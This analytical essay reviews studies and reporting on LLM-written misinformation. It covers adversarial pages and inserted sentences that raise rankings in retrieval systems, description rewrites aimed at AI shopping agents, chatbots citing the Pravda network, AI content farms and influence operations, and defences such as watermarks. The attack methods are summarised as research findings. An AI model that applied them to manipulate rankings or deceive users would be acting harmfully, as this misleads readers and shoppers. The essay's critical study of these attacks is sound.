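In *Adversarial Attacks against Neural Ranking Models via In-Context Learning*, Bigdeli, Bagheri and colleagues (2025) tested retrieval with 49 health questions, such as whether vitamin D can cure Covid-19. The questions came from two public collections in which assessors had labelled web pages as helpful or harmful. GPT-4o wrote new misleading pages, and four ranking programs ranked them against up to ten helpful pages per question. The main measure was the share of helpful pages that the average new page outranked.

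| How GPT-4o produced the page | Helpful pages outranked |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase or rewrite of a harmful page | Often under 50% |
| Accurate page with its facts reversed | 59% to 72% |
| New page modelled on harmful pages about other questions | About 90% on average |
| New page from the question and the desired answer alone | Up to 99.2% |

In many cases, the paraphrases and rewrites ranked lower than harmful pages written by people. Plain rewriting had also done little for product descriptions and headlines. The new pages probably did better because GPT-4o wrote them in response to the question, while an ordinary web page may address it only in passing. If so, an accurate page written the same way should rank just as high. The experiment did not include such pages, so it shows that the ranking programs failed to penalise falsehood but not whether they favoured it.

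Many of the pages meant to mislead did not promote the false answer. When GPT-4o judged the pages it had modelled on other questions, 85.2% of those on general medicine took the intended false position, but only 67.9% of those on Covid-19 did. When a DeepSeek model wrote the Covid-19 pages, the figure was 31.1%, yet these pages outranked about 95% or more of the helpful ones. Some of the high ranking scores therefore belong to pages that did not promote the false answer. The pages' success at avoiding detection is also less impressive for this reason. GPT-4o passed 97.9% of DeepSeek's Covid-19 pages when asked to flag adversarial content, but most of those pages had not taken the false position.

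### Adding one sentence to an existing page

A forger can add to an existing page instead of writing a new one. In *Led to Mislead* (2026), Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues trained language models to write a single sentence that raises a page's rank for a given search. The sentence has to fit the topic without answering or repeating the query, and the rest of the page stays the same. As in the LANCE attack on news recommenders, the models learned from examples that had succeeded or failed against a ranking program.

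The table shows how many pages reached the top places with the stronger of two trained models. MiniLM, the program used in training, had ranked the pages 51st to 100th or 996th to 1,000th.

| Ranking program | 51st–100th: now in top 10 | 51st–100th: now in top 50 | 996th–1,000th: now in top 10 | 996th–1,000th: now in top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 44.5% | 95.8% | 22.2% | 70.5% |
| Qwen3, which compares embeddings | 27.6% | 84.6% | 4.6% | 31.4% |
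| RankZephyr, a language model | 19.0% | 62.2% | 5.6% | 25.5% |

The sentences also worked on programs not used in the training, though less well. The comparison slightly understates how well they worked there, because some pages started lower on those programs. On Qwen3, pages from the higher group climbed 129 places on average, so some must have started below the top 100.

*Led to Mislead* states that the trained model no longer needs access to the ranking program. But its procedure for producing the final page tries several sentences in several positions, has the program rank each version, and keeps the best one. An attacker who couldn't run those checks would probably do worse.

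The pages came from MS MARCO and were not selected for being false, so the experiment measures how far one added sentence can raise a poorly ranked page, whatever the page says. The added sentences also made the pages slightly less predictable. Average perplexity rose from 37.3 to 42.4 among the training examples from the higher group, which is another reason to doubt that low perplexity alone explains high rankings.

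### Editing film descriptions

*Stealthy LLM-Driven Data Poisoning Attacks Against Embedding-Based Retrieval-Augmented Recommender Systems* (Nazary, Deldjoo and colleagues, 2025) measured both stages in a film recommender. The system retrieved 50 films for each user, then narrowed them to a final list of 20. A language model edited the descriptions of obscure films to raise their rank and those of popular films to lower theirs. It added emotional words, phrases borrowed from descriptions of films in the other group, or both.

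The researchers compared an OpenAI embedding model with a Sentence Transformer, a type of embedding model that anyone can download. The table shows the films' average place before the edits and the range across the three kinds of edit afterwards.

| Films and stage | OpenAI, before | OpenAI, after | Sentence Transformer, before | Sentence Transformer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure, retrieval | 31.5 | 25.2 to 28.7 | 21.0 | 29.2 to 33.0 |
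| Obscure, final list | 7.0 | 4.7 to 8.3 | 5.3 | 6.4 to 8.0 |
| Popular, retrieval | 25.6 | 20.6 to 24.7 | 27.0 | 21.7 to 25.9 |
| Popular, final list | 5.7 | 5.0 to 5.9 | 5.0 | 4.4 to 4.8 |

These final lists relied on summaries of users' tastes written by a language model. The researchers also tested lists based on a fixed template. Across all the results, the edits raised obscure films in eight of nine comparisons with OpenAI's embedding model, but lowered them in eight of nine with the Sentence Transformer. Edits meant to push popular films down raised them in 16 of 18 comparisons. These figures support Nazary and colleagues' conclusion that small edits can promote obscure films, but only for OpenAI's model. They don't support the conclusion that small edits can also suppress popular films.

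Even that result is uncertain, because the average ranks for obscure films in the final lists seem to be based on very few recommendations. They include 4.67, 8.25 and 1.00, which are typical of averages of a few whole numbers. If the average covers only lists in which a film appeared, it is also a poor measure of exposure, because an edit that put a film near the bottom of many more lists would seem to have harmed it.

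The edits were also less subtle than the study suggests. The researchers told the model to change no more than 10% of a description, but in one published example the text grew from 11 words to 25. In another, the model added a sentence about a different film, "Cyber Love", to the description of "Wings of Hope".

### What AI shopping agents choose

An AI shopping agent chooses a product for its user, so a seller may want to write for the agent instead of a human shopper. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested how agents choose in a mock shop. Each page showed eight similar products, so there was no retrieval stage. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and had to choose something that would suit a typical person.

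After 200 trials, another language model received each product's share of sales and rewrote one product's description, with instructions not to invent features. The agents then completed another 200 trials with the products in the same positions as before.

The product's share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude, 4.8 with Gemini and 5.6 with GPT-4.1, but the effect was very uneven. Of 24 combinations of agent and product category, 18 showed no statistically significant change. The other six gained between 9.0 and 23.6 points and account for about nine-tenths of the total gain. A single rewrite will therefore usually achieve little, but a seller who can test several cheaply may find one that works.

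Other parts of the listing had larger effects. For a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time, an "Overall Pick" badge raised that to 20–43%, depending on the model. A rating 0.1 stars higher raised it to 15–20%, while a "Sponsored" label lowered it to 8–9%. A seller who used fake reviews to raise a product's rating might therefore gain more than one who rewrote its description.

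The main experiment had no correct answer, so a product's gain doesn't show that the agent chose badly. Allouah and colleagues tested the agents' judgement separately by giving one of several otherwise identical products a rating 0.1 stars higher. Even with no seller trying to influence them, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose the higher-rated product 28.7% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 15%.

*Incumbent Advantage*, the study of persuasive copy for a fictional brand, found that made-up evidence swayed models much more than sales pressure did. The rewrites in the mock shop were supposed to contain no made-up evidence, so their average effect probably doesn't show how much a dishonest seller could achieve. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), an agent chooses between two products with similar prices and ratings, a simpler test that could help isolate the effect of wording.

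Wording that works on one agent may fail after an update. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the agent switched from favouring the bottom row of products to the top row, and the products' market shares changed substantially.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known case outside the laboratory is the Pravda network, a group of websites that spread pro-Kremlin claims. One of its sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes about 150 sites that copy material from Russian state media and influencers rather than write their own. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that the network relies heavily on machine translation. The case therefore offers little evidence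 about whether a language model's style makes a falsehood more effective, but it does bear on whether false text published in bulk can reach people through AI answers.

Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) argued that this kind of text can mislead AI assistants in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, an audit for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. They reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. They also said that the network was deliberately targeting chatbots instead of human readers, a tactic known as LLM grooming. They claimed that the 3.6 million articles it published in 2024 were now part of Western AI systems' output, but an audit of 15 false stories can't establish that.

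Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) replied in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* with *LLMs grooming or data voids?* They asked four chatbots 13 questions, each four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site. They attributed the citations mainly to "data voids", topics on which little reliable text exists.

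The two teams chose and worded their questions differently.

| | Sadeghi and Blachez | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Claims | 15 false stories spread by the network | 5 from the NewsGuard audit, 3 widely debunked, 5 matching obscure Pravda stories |
| Form of request | Probably neutral, leading and malicious versions | A yes-or-no question, with a request for sources |
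| Repeated or supported the falsehood | 33.5% | 5% |

NewsGuard did not publish its full list of prompts or its rules for classifying answers, but its results suggest that each chatbot answered three prompts about each story. The chatbots debunked the false stories in 48.2% of answers and gave no clear answer in 18.2%, which fits a total of 450 answers. In a later audit, NewsGuard put every claim to the chatbot as a neutral question, as a leading question that treated the claim as fact, and as a malicious request for text that repeated it. If the 2025 audit did the same, a third of its prompts tested whether a chatbot would refuse to write propaganda, which is different from testing whether false pages had misled it.

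NewsGuard and Alyukov and colleagues both tested the claim that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, but they worded their questions very differently. NewsGuard asked why Zelensky had done this, according to Daily Declaration's *Sobering Study Uncovers Russian Propaganda in AI Chatbots* (2025), while Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had. To answer the "why" question correctly, a chatbot has to reject the premise, whereas the other question prompts it to check the claim.

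Wording probably explains part of the gap between 33% and 5%, but other factors may have contributed. The later study included three questions on which the press had already published many corrections. It also took place on 22 April 2025, several weeks after the NewsGuard audit drew attention to some of the same claims, so a chatbot's search might have found more pages debunking them by then.

### Flooding the web or filling a gap?

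The three questions about widely debunked claims produced no Pravda citations. All 34 came from the narrower questions, 14 from those taken from NewsGuard and 20 from those that matched obscure Pravda stories. Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would have produced citations for every kind of question, so they see this pattern as evidence for data voids.

But the two explanations are compatible. A flood of false pages should have the most effect where few accurate pages compete with them, so a successful campaign would also produce citations mainly on obscure topics. Lawfare describes how a false story can exploit a data void when many fringe sites repeat the same specific terms. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be targeting such gaps.

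Alyukov and colleagues doubt that the Pravda network does this, because it republishes pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media cover the subject. That is evidence about the network's intentions, but such a network will still fill some gaps unintentionally. The researchers also wrote five of their questions to match claims that appeared only in Pravda stories, so other sources were scarce by design. A more direct test would be to ask the same questions with and without Pravda pages in the search results, which neither team did.

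Their figures are more informative about the two stages of an AI answer, retrieving a page and endorsing its claim. A Pravda site appeared in 34 of the 416 answers (8.2%), and four of those (11.8%) used it to support a false claim, which is about 1% of all answers. When a false page got through retrieval, the chatbot usually did not endorse its claim.

Citation rates varied widely between chatbots. ChatGPT and Gemini never cited a Pravda site and Grok did so six times, so Microsoft's Copilot must have made the other 28 citations, in 35% of its answers to the ten narrower questions. Of the 30 answers that cited Pravda without supporting the false claim, only one identified the site as a source of disinformation, and about a third treated it as one side of "conflicting reports".

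Most of the 21 false answers didn't cite Pravda. Gemini gave about 14 of them, and none of its answers contained a Pravda link. Neither an abundance of Pravda pages in the search results nor a shortage of better ones obviously explains Gemini's errors. The model may have learned the claims in training, found them on other sites or guessed wrong. Alyukov and colleagues think it unlikely that the chatbots made the claims up, because several supported the same falsehoods. But their test can't rule out that Pravda influenced the training data, since chatbots wouldn't cite that data in their answers.

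### Audits from 2026

NewsGuard counted 370 sites in the Pravda network by April 2026, 286 of them active. That month it tested Mistral's chatbot, Le Chat, on ten false claims from Russian, Iranian and Chinese sources about the war in Iran. The Decoder's *Mistral's Le Chat spreads Iran war disinformation* reports error rates of 50% in English and 56.6% in French. With three versions of each claim, that is 15 and 17 errors out of 30, a difference of only two answers. Asked a leading question about a typhus outbreak on a French aircraft carrier, Le Chat repeated the false story and cited a Pravda site. A false page can therefore still get through both stages, though one case doesn't show how often this happens.

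A larger audit in July 2026 examined a different source, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which presents itself as a human rights group. It was founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary group, and is under EU and US sanctions. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reports that researchers at the think tank Demos took 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles and put them to five models in English, French and German. All five models cited the foundation favourably at some point.

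In 16.6% of answers, the model endorsed the claims or presented them uncritically as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without mentioning that the source was under sanctions, and 52% rejected or debunked the claims in some way. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 5% that Alyukov and colleagues reported in the Harvard journal, because Demos used a broader definition of failure. If Alyukov and colleagues had also counted the ten or so answers that treated Pravda as one side of a dispute, their figure would have been about 7%.

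The Demos researchers also took their questions from the foundation's own articles. Some of the claims, such as one that Ukraine was putting dead soldiers' bodies into meat products, were so lurid that few reliable outlets would have covered them, so the result fits the data-void explanation. It also fits deliberate manipulation. Carl Miller, who worked on the audit, said that hundreds of technical details had helped the foundation pass as a genuine charity and made its documents more visible to AI systems.

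Some of the models in the Demos audit were not ones that ordinary users encounter. OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 Mini, which had cited the foundation in support of the human-meat story, had been available only to developers and had since been retired. Mistral said the audit tested its raw model rather than its finished product, which has additional safeguards.

In a January audit, Policy Genome put seven questions about Russian propaganda to six Western, Russian and Chinese chatbots. It found that the likelihood of a false or propagandistic answer depended on the language of the question (Euronews, 2026). Alyukov and colleagues asked all their questions in English, so their low error rate may not hold in other languages.

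## How much of this happens outside the laboratory?

Evidence from real campaigns can show that someone used an LLM to write misleading text, that their output grew, that people saw the text, or that it changed what people believed. Use is the easiest to establish, because forgers sometimes publish a chatbot's stray remarks by mistake and AI companies can inspect their customers' accounts. Changes of belief are the hardest. The damage depends on three quantities:

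people misled = stories × readers per story × share of readers misled

If an LLM doubles the number of stories but total readership stays the same, each story gets half as many readers on average. Higher output alone is therefore not enough to show harm.

### A propaganda site before and after it adopted an LLM

Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet. In December 2023, the BBC and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub revealed that the site belonged to a Russian influence operation. The site's journalists were fictional, and most of its articles were filler taken from other outlets to make it look genuine. The operators mixed in more than a dozen invented stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine. One was that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including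 members of the US Congress, repeated it on social media.

Until 20 September 2023, the site copied its filler word for word, mainly from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, and The Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American site. It then switched to rewriting articles with an LLM, mostly from Fox News and Russian state media. The date is clear because the operators accidentally published some of the model's notes. A note from the first day mentioned OpenAI's GPT-3. In another, the model wrote that the article "favors Republicans and Trump while portraying Democrats and Biden in a negative light". The operators also had a model score articles for importance, presumably to help choose which ones to rewrite.

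Wack and colleagues collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023, about 94 a day. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in the busier part of the earlier period. A comparison with the two months just before the switch would have exaggerated the increase, because output had slumped. Wack and colleagues acknowledge that the operation may have changed in other ways at the same time.

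Faster writing is unlikely to explain the increase, because copying an article takes less effort than having a model rewrite it. The model may have helped by choosing articles and by making more sources usable. The operators previously needed articles that already had the right slant, but with the model they could take a neutral or Russian-language report and have it slanted or translated. The count also includes filler, so it doesn't show whether the site published more invented stories.

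Wack and colleagues report that the site covered a wider range of topics too. They used a statistical model to divide each article among 28 topics, then calculated its entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

pᵢ is the share of the article that belongs to topic i, and an article on a single topic scores 0. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, an increase of 55%, which Wack and colleagues call almost double. If they used natural logarithms, this is roughly like going from articles that are 92% one topic and 8% another to articles split 83% and 17%. The measure describes how much each article mixes topics, not how many topics the site covers, so a site that published one single-topic article on each of the 28 topics would score 0.

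The wider choice of sources is better evidence of breadth. The articles' emphasis also changed between June and October. A separate program scored articles from 0 to 1 on how well they matched a subject, and the average score rose from 0.29 to 0.69 for guns and from 0.61 to 0.83 for crime, while it fell from 0.57 to 0.39 for US domestic news. Both increases remained after Wack and colleagues accounted for coverage of Ukraine and of Israel, where war broke out that October.

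To test persuasion, they randomly chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and showed them to 880 American adults. Articles from both periods substantially increased agreement with their main claims. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could be due to chance. Participants found the website about equally credible in both periods (a difference of 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1, p = 0.513). These figures imply a margin of error of about ±0.036, so a large change in credibility is unlikely. But the margin does not account for differences between articles, and ten per period is a small sample.

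The copied articles were a strong baseline in this test because they came from established propaganda outlets. The LLM's articles roughly matched them, while the site published far more. But the two sets covered different stories, so the test does not isolate the effect of wording. It also measured people who had agreed to read the articles, not the site's ordinary visitors.

### Counting AI-written news sites

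DC Weekly was one of many such sites. By March 2026, NewsGuard (2026) had identified 3,006 "AI content farms". To qualify, a site must publish a substantial amount of AI-written material without clearly disclosing it, and must look like the work of human journalists. A detector from Pangram, which also estimated the share of machine-written Amazon reviews, finds candidate sites, and NewsGuard's analysts remove false positives.

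Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues give the same total across 16 languages in *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, NewsGuard's running tally. But they add a fourth condition, that there is strong evidence the site publishes without much human oversight, so it is unclear whether a site with careful human editors could be on the list.

NewsGuard counts a site whether or not it publishes anything false. It says that these sites often originate false claims, but does not say what share of their articles are false. For example, a site called News 24 reported that Coca-Cola had threatened to withdraw its Super Bowl sponsorship if the rapper Bad Bunny performed, but Coca-Cola was not a sponsor. The story carried advertisements from Expedia, AT&T and other large companies, whose money reaches such sites through automated advertising systems.

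The total more than doubled in a year, to 3,006, and NewsGuard puts current growth at 300 to 500 sites a month. Even 300 a month would add 3,600 in a year, more than the entire list, so the rate must have risen recently, either because the sites are multiplying faster or because the new detector is finding them faster. NewsGuard's first count, in April 2023, was only 49 sites. Its analysts had searched for phrases that chatbots commonly produce, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, and this method misses any site whose operator deletes those phrases. The rise from 49 to 3,006 therefore reflects both real growth and better detection. NewsGuard and Pangram also sell tools for avoiding these sites, so they have an interest in a high count.

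The French journalist Jean-Marc Manach has found more than 15,000 AI-generated news sites in French alone, according to *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026). This is five times NewsGuard's total for all 16 languages, so Manach and NewsGuard must differ in what they count or how hard they searched. Fewer than 300 operators run most of the sites Manach found, so the number of sites is a poor measure of how many people are behind them.

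Manach told Press Gazette, a British trade publication for journalists, that most of the operators are experts in search engine optimisation. His count stood at about 4,000 at the time. They earn money from advertisements, or from links meant to raise other websites' search rankings. State propaganda appears to be a smaller part of the business. NewsGuard linked 358 of its sites, or 12%, to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation that imitates local newspapers. Neither count measures readership, and many of these sites may have almost no readers.

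### What OpenAI found in its customers' accounts

An AI company can see how a campaign used its model, then search online for what the campaign published. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI described two such investigations in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that operators who appeared to be in Iran had invented seven journalists. Between July 2025 and October 2026, about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under these names, roughly as many as DC Weekly published in an average day. The operators used ChatGPT to improve long articles about the conflict between the US and Iran and to prepare pitches to editors.

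The same operators also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which attracted few likes, views or replies. Some of the outlets that ran the articles had large audiences, including one with nearly two million Facebook followers, though OpenAI's figures don't show how many of those followers read the articles. The group used the same model for both tasks, so a difference in writing ability is unlikely to explain the contrast. Unlike the comments, the articles ran in publications that already had a readership and a reputation.

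NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that one of the fake authors posted on Daily Kos, a progressive US site, in a community section where anyone can publish without review. Middle East Monitor, a British outlet, published at least 21 articles by four of the authors. Darren Linvill of Clemson University told NPR that AI had made the language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, and that an Iranian operation would have struggled with this a few years earlier. His judgement is informed, but nobody has compared the campaign's success with and without ChatGPT.

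The fake journalists could deceive readers without making false claims. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) describes one of them, "Ervin B. Hoskins", who warned Americans in a small Florida newspaper about the consequences of war with Iran. A fact-checker could find every statement in such a column accurate and still not notice that its author did not exist.

The Russian campaign relied less on machine-written text. Its operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America and recruited local people, who wrote much of what it published and apparently did not know whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, but also to create fake leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings. Some of their false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials, but these responses do not show how many people believed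 the claims.

OpenAI said one of the Russian schemes appeared to have reached further than any other influence operation it had found. The operators reported impersonating an education authority in Peru and tricking schools into holding events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet covered one event, a Polish outlet picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring Bandera's supporters from entry. The scheme spread because of a false identity and a real event, neither of which requires a language model. The operators sometimes took credit for events they had not caused, so their reports are unreliable.

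OpenAI concluded that both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age" and that AI made some of the work easier. Other cases fit that description. *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company banned accounts that promoted a supposed think tank in Israel using real researchers' names. In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two campaigns, probably from China. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports that OpenAI rated these campaigns 1 and 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads, and that they got little attention beyond their own networks.

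This evidence is biased towards campaigns that fail or make mistakes. OpenAI can only report on accounts it catches, and a group that runs an open model on its own computers doesn't need an account. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to say its products gave propagandists little help.

Political use of AI is not always meant to deceive. *Generative Propaganda*, which shares its title with the paper by Wack and colleagues, is based on interviews with influencers, political consultants and advertisers in India. These people mainly wanted to persuade, and they often made their use of AI obvious to reduce legal and reputational risks.

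### When recommenders supply the audience

The clearest real cases involving recommenders concern news publishers. Press Gazette reports that Google Discover, a feed of articles that Google selects for each user, recommended completely false stories from French sites, many of which publish AI-generated text. One story claimed that banknotes would cease to exist in France from October 2025, and another that the government would take money from savings accounts to finance the war in Ukraine. According to Manach, the sites translate real journalism or have AI paraphrase it to rank in Discover and AI search.

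These cases show that publishers use LLMs to seek recommendations and sometimes get them, but not that the articles were recommended because of their wording. One of Press Gazette's interviewees believes spammers may also buy lapsed web addresses and relaunch them. A recommender might rank articles from an old address above those from a new one. Manach says the spammers use several tactics. The LANCE experiments, by contrast, changed only the text.

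Copies of real journalism can also take readers away from the original publisher. 404 Media's *Google News Is Boosting Garbage AI-Generated Articles* found several sites in Google News that used AI to copy other outlets' work. Google replied that it tries to remove spam but doesn't focus on whether a person or a machine wrote an article. That policy avoids penalising honest publishers who use AI, but it means Google must find other signs that an article is a copy.

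PYMNTS's *AI Fake News Found Its Perfect Home in Google Discover* describes an advertising fraud in which sites published false articles, then sent people notifications about fake arrest warrants and bank deposits and earned money from each click. The clicks are some evidence that people took the notifications seriously, but not that they believed the original articles.

In *Facebook's News Slop Economy*, Lavigne, Desblancs-Patel and colleagues (2026) traced a network of 340 Facebook pages that spread fabricated stories across Canada, the US, the UK and Europe to earn advertising revenue.

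Manipulation by sellers is much harder to observe than fake news. Anyone can read a fake news site or look up a fake journalist's name. A shopper sees only the current version of a product description, and can't tell whether the seller tried many other words first. Buyers also have no reason to complain if the description is accurate.

An outside observer could look for sudden jumps in exposure instead. Zhang and colleagues used guided word substitution to promote beauty products, and an observer with 200 test accounts would see their gain as a rise from about one list to six. That would be a useful signal for a product already under suspicion. But if all 12,101 products in the catalogue were equally popular, about 20 would appear on five or more of the 200 lists by chance. In a real shop, price cuts, advertising and seasonal demand would cause many more jumps.

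The platform itself could investigate more easily, since it can record every edit and every list. But it may have little reason to publish evidence that sellers can manipulate its rankings.

### Does supply matter if nobody is reading?

Simon, Altay and Mercier argued in 2023 that demand and distribution, rather than supply or quality, limit misinformation. On this view, people who want false stories already have plenty and everyone else rarely encounters them, so making such stories easier to produce or better written changes little. According to the news site LAist, Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations for OpenAI, said in 2024 that AI increases the volume of propaganda and improves translation but does not solve the main problem, which is distribution. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) reported that the campaigns it covered had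 gained no significant audience from using the company's services.

Others emphasise how much cheaper disinformation has become to produce. *Industrialized Deception* argues that computing power, and no longer human labour, constrains disinformation campaigns. An investigator at Alethea, a company that detects disinformation, said in Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) that generative AI has lowered the cost of entry enough for many more firms to offer influence campaigns for hire. The Iranian campaign may be an example, since OpenAI thought it looked like the work of a commercial contractor. But neither argument shows that more people read the disinformation.

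Several of the cases support the sceptics' view. The Iranian operators could produce comments in bulk, but hardly anyone responded to the comments. The China-linked campaigns also attracted little attention. DC Weekly published thousands of articles, but only a few are known to have spread widely. Those were carefully invented stories that a wider network promoted on social media and through outlets in West Africa, Turkey, India and Egypt.

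The sceptics' argument is weaker where better or more plentiful text helps a campaign reach readers. If Linvill is right, ChatGPT improved the Iranian operators' English, which helped them reach the readers of established outlets. At DC Weekly, the machine-written filler probably helped the invented stories look like a real newspaper's work. Both campaigns still needed a way to reach readers, but an LLM made it easier to get one.

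Recommenders can also let an operator improve the odds of finding an audience by running more sites. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a new site has a 2% chance each month of getting a story into Google Discover. If the chances are independent, an operator with 50 sites has a 64% chance each month that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). The operator needs no followers, because Google supplies the audience. Before language models, writing for 50 sites would have cost far more than most of them could earn.

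Demand for misinformation also matters differently in a feed, because someone who sees a false story about their savings in Discover may only have been interested in their savings. People have limited time to read, so extra false stories do the most harm if they replace accurate reporting in the feed. The published counts of sites and articles don't measure how often that happens.

How far fake news spreads also depends on which company distributes it. Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, Huo (2026) reported in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* on sites of unknown origin that targeted important House races. ChatGPT drew on these sites in its answers, while Google's products avoided promoting them. As with the Pravda network, a site with few direct visitors may gain readers through an AI assistant, and ordinary traffic figures would not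 count those readers.

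## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

False or manipulative text does little harm until a platform shows it to someone, so platforms are well placed to stop it. They can't rely on language models to refuse to write it, because a forger can switch to another model, and fake-news detectors struggle with new or mostly true stories. Platforms can check who wrote a text, look for signs of manipulation, make their rankings less sensitive to wording, or use evidence from outside the text. Many of these checks also flag honest writers, which is often their main drawback.

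### Detecting machine authorship

A machine-text detector looks for traces that language models leave, such as unusually predictable words or favourite phrases. It works without help from the company that made the model, but its accuracy depends heavily on the kind of text. Schäfer and colleagues' 2026 detector was almost perfect only on familiar kinds of text. The ready-made detectors that Zhou and Zhan tested missed nearly all short machine-written posts at thresholds that kept false alarms rare.

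Even a perfect detector of machine-written text would be poor at finding deception, because honest sellers and publishers use language models too. Suppose 100 of 10,000 listings are manipulated, and a model wrote all of those and 30% of the honest ones. The detector would flag 3,070 listings, of which only 3.3% are manipulated. A shop that demoted every flagged listing would demote about 30 honest listings for each manipulated one.

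The detector would also miss manipulation that involves little machine writing. The seller who greatly increased a conditioner's exposure changed only one word in its title, from "Nutrition" to "Nourishment", which leaves almost nothing for a detector to find.

Signs of AI authorship are more useful as a reason to investigate further. NewsGuard uses a detector to find possible AI content farms, and its analysts then check the sites. An editor could treat a pitch from an unknown journalist the same way.

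### Watermarks

A company that runs a language model can make the model's text easier to recognise by adding a watermark, a hidden pattern in the choice of words. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains one method, a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. A model often has several suitable next words, such as "overcast" or "grey" for the weather, and normally picks one using a random number. With a watermark, the choice depends instead on a secret key and the few preceding words. Readers don't notice the pattern, but someone with the key can check whether the words fit it.

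The mark is easier to detect in longer texts, as a simplified example shows. Suppose the key labels every candidate word 0 or 1, as if by tossing a coin, and the model is more likely to choose words labelled 1. About half the words in ordinary text would be labelled 1, compared with perhaps 60% in marked text. An ordinary text of 25 words reaches 60% by chance about one time in five, but one of 400 words does so only about once in 25,000 times.

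Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code on marking AI content, says watermarks reduce quality only in texts shorter than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). Most of the text in the recommender attacks is shorter than that. The Amazon reviews that Meng and colleagues sampled averaged 30 words, and ATR's product descriptions had at most 100. Watermarks therefore suit news articles much better than listings or reviews.

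Watermarks are weaker on factual passages, where the model has less choice of words. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" is correct, so the watermark can't change the next word without introducing an error.

A watermark's strength also depends on how many of the words the model chose, regardless of who supplied the ideas. If Claude translates an accurate report, the translation carries the mark because Claude chose every word. But if Claude only corrects the grammar of a false story written by a person, the mark may be too faint to detect.

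Anthropic expects the watermark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite. A forger could get such a rewrite from an open model that adds no watermark. Honest writers have no reason to do this, so the watermark may appear more often in their text than in text by determined forgers.

Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the models that now watermark their text, including several released before the EU rules took effect. For six older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control word choice. A missing watermark is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote the text.

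Few people can check text for the watermark, because Anthropic offers its text detector only in a private preview, to groups such as regulators, fact-checkers, news organisations and researchers. The detector also finds only Claude's watermark, because each company has its own key. PPC Land's *Claude text gains invisible watermarks across 5 Anthropic products* reports that the EU code's requirement for interoperable detection takes effect on 2 February 2027.

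Watermarking places little burden on the company that runs the model. Anthropic describes the effect on speed as negligible and found no loss of quality in its own tests. When Google served watermarked answers to some Gemini users, those users' ratings did not differ significantly from ratings of unmarked answers.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable format. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), this has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems placed on the market on or after that date. Providers of older systems had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

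Publishers have a separate duty, also from 2 August, to clearly label AI-generated or AI-manipulated text on matters of public interest, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). The law firm Barnes & Thornburg says in *Anthropic is now watermarking Claude’s text* that this duty does not apply if there has been genuine, documented human review or editorial control by someone legally responsible for the publication.

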